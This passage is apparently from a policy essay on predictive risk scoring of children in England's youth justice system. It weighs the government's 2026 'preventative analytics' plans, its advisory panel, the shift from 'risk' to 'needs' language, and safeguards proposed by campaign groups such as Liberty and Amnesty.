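Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), a group that included police staff as well as academics, argue in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that an imperfect tool is often better than none. They complain that critics of algorithms often forget that without a tool, a person still makes the decision, and that person may be biased, inconsistent and unable to explain it. They cite another review, of 31 direct comparisons, that also generally favoured structured tools. They also mention a study in which judges gave more favourable decisions after a meal break, but this evidence is weaker because critics later found that the order of the cases wasn't random.

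This is a good argument when someone has to make a decision. A court must decide whether to detain a 16-year-old charged with robbery, and refusing to use a questionnaire won't remove the judge's own assumptions. But nobody has to decide which of a city's eleven-year-olds will become robbers. If the council doesn't screen them, nobody will make any judgement about most of those children's criminality.

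### Innocence, poverty and abuse

Opponents of target lists often appeal to the presumption of innocence. In its strict legal sense, the presumption protects people accused of a particular crime, and putting someone on a list does not accuse them of one. The European Commission nevertheless links the AI Act's ban to this principle, noting that the ban applies before any investigation begins. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), a case brought partly by a boy whom police had arrested at 11. It objected to Britain's practice of keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people who were never convicted, and thought this could be especially harmful to children.

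An agency should have evidence about what a child has done before it imposes anything he can't refuse. Supporters of risk scoring argue that prevention isn't punishment, and that argument works for voluntary offers. Nobody thinks a school presumes a child guilty when it offers him extra reading lessons. But the argument doesn't excuse repeated searches or visits after midnight, which a boy will experience as punishment whatever the police call them.

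It is unjust to use information about poverty or abuse against a child. It seems perverse, for example, to raise a girl's risk score because someone hurt her or because her family receives housing support. But a council that removed abuse from its records to make scoring fairer could overlook children in danger. A social worker needs to know about violence at home to protect a child, while a patrol officer deciding whom to stop usually doesn't. Sharing this information too widely could also put children at risk, if they stop telling teachers about violence because they fear that police will find out.

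Missing a child in danger can be far worse than making an unnecessary visit, as defenders of early screening argue. But the Southport murders, the British government's main example, are weak support for a new score because agencies already knew about the killer. The Ministry of Justice concludes that agencies failed to coordinate and to act decisively as concerns grew. Better sharing of specific warnings might have helped, and that doesn't require a forecast for every other child.

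### England's plans in 2026

The British government began to describe its plans for "preventative analytics" in England and Wales in February 2026, when the youth justice minister, Jake Richards, spoke to the Sunday Times. Members of Parliament then asked what data the programme would use. In the written answer *Crime Prevention*, Richards (2026) said that no one had chosen the datasets yet but that they might cover youth justice, education, health and social care. He promised that the programme would not make automated decisions about individual children. He gave the same answer word for word when he was asked which health data schools and police would receive.

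The White Paper of May 2026 says that machine learning could help professionals see where support would be most effective. It acknowledges the risks of bias, stigma and unnecessary criminalisation, and says tools should "inform, not replace" professional judgement. The Ministry of Justice was considering preventative analytics as an early priority for a new innovation fund worth at least £1.5 million over two years from 2027. It had not yet named a model or decided what one would predict, so critics were responding mainly to its general intention.

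Andrew Neilson of the Howard League, a prison reform charity, feared a return to a "hyperactive State" that meddles in young people's lives. In the Howard League's *The youth justice White Paper* (2026), he recalled that about 3,000 children were in custody in 2007, when an earlier Labour government gave police incentives to arrest children. By March 2026 the number had fallen to 345. This history shows that a government can draw many more children into the justice system while believing that it is preventing crime. It doesn't show that offering children more help would fill the prisons again, and Neilson agrees that proportionate early help is essential. He also found the White Paper's passage on machine learning too vague to judge.

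The government's main safeguard so far is an advisory panel. The terms of reference in the Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026) allow it both to suggest uses of machine learning and to review them. It has no power to make decisions, the minister responsible for the policy chairs it, and members may not disclose information that isn't already public. The ministry calls the panel independent in *Members appointed to the Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026). The members, who are volunteers, include several professors of law and criminology, two people who work in youth justice and an analyst from Barclays. They are well qualified to give frank advice, but a panel chaired by the minister can't replace an outside regulator. The ministry also didn't appoint anyone to speak for children or their families.

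The panel first met in late June, and the Ministry of Justice published a summary in August. Members wanted staff to check the data for hidden bias and to involve caseworkers, children and families in designing any new method. The ministry said it would consider the advice and report back at the next meeting, due in autumn 2026.

### "Needs" instead of "risk"

Panel members also objected to describing children in terms of "risk" and "prevention" within youth justice, which they thought was inherently negative and could itself help to criminalise children. Staff might treat poverty or a disability as a reason to expect crime rather than as a sign that a child lacked support. The panel preferred to talk about a child's "needs" and "strengths". The government's own documents use both vocabularies, and the panel's terms of reference mention identifying need and understanding risk in the same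 sentence.

Kent and colleagues explain that a risk assessment is meant to prevent harm, while a needs assessment looks for help that would benefit the person. The two can identify different children. A boy who has committed three robberies may be at high risk of committing another but refuse every kind of help, while a quiet girl who can't follow her lessons because of a language disorder may have almost no risk of offending but benefit greatly from speech therapy.

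But changing the label won't turn one kind of list into the other. If developers train a model to predict cautions and convictions, a high "needs" score still means that a child resembles children who got cautions and convictions. Kent and colleagues describe a similar problem with DASH, a form that British police use in domestic abuse cases. Its designers meant it to structure a conversation with the victim, but its grades determine who gets specialist help, so it works as a prediction. In one study, officers' predictions based on it were not much better than chance. Kent and colleagues argue that any tool used in this way should face the same scrutiny as one designed to predict.

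The new vocabulary would make a difference if it changed what the model predicts and who receives the results. To measure need, developers would have to look at outcomes such as untreated health problems or reading difficulties, or use trials to find out which children benefit from a mentor. Families should also be free to refuse. If police can see the result and a refusal counts against the child, the agency is still managing risk.

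### Choosing safeguards

Amnesty wants all governments to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. A ban would protect even children who never learn that anyone has scored them. But it would end useful tools as well as bad ones, and officers could go back to drawing up lists from memory. Banning the score would not have helped the teenagers in New South Wales whom officers listed despite low scores. A legal limit on what officers may do to people because they are listed would have protected them better.

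Keeping scores away from the police would deal with this more directly, at least for children who have not offended. Social workers could still pass on a specific threat, such as a boy's plan to stab a classmate, without giving officers access to every child's score. But British ministers want education, social care, youth justice and police to share more information. Without a firm rule about what each service may share with the others, a list that a council creates to offer help could easily reach the police.

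Liberty's *Predictive policing* proposes rules for police tools but not a general ban. The campaign group wants independent testing before use, continuous checks afterwards, and a ban on any system that proves unsafe or discriminatory. It also wants a traceable record of how each decision was made and a named person responsible for it. These rules would have exposed the problems with Bristol's models much sooner, because nobody could have used them after losing the code. Liberty wants Police.AI, a body the government created in early 2026, to become a regulator with the power to enforce these standards. An audit of the software alone would still miss much of the harm, so auditors would also need the logs of visits and stops.

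Liberty also wants anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision to be told about it and given enough information to challenge it. A family may be the first to notice that a child's file includes a stranger's conviction or an arrest that led nowhere, and this would help them challenge it. Police sometimes have a reason to keep the criteria secret, because Kent and colleagues warn that people who know them could hide or manipulate them. That is a serious concern when a man is under investigation for trafficking, but much less so for a pupil, who would change an attendance score by going to school.

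A better argument for caution is that telling a boy he is likely to commit robbery could do harm. An agency can avoid this by explaining which records it used, what it is offering and how to object, without announcing a prediction. The right to object also has to have a practical effect, which it did not for Amsterdam's families.

Scores should also expire because children can change, as defenders of early intervention often point out. Regular reviews are not enough, because officials can renew cases, as police in New South Wales often did. A stricter rule would remove a child automatically after, say, six months unless someone produced new evidence about the child's own behaviour. The agency would also have to make sure that others deleted their copies, or the child could stay on an informal list, as happened in London.
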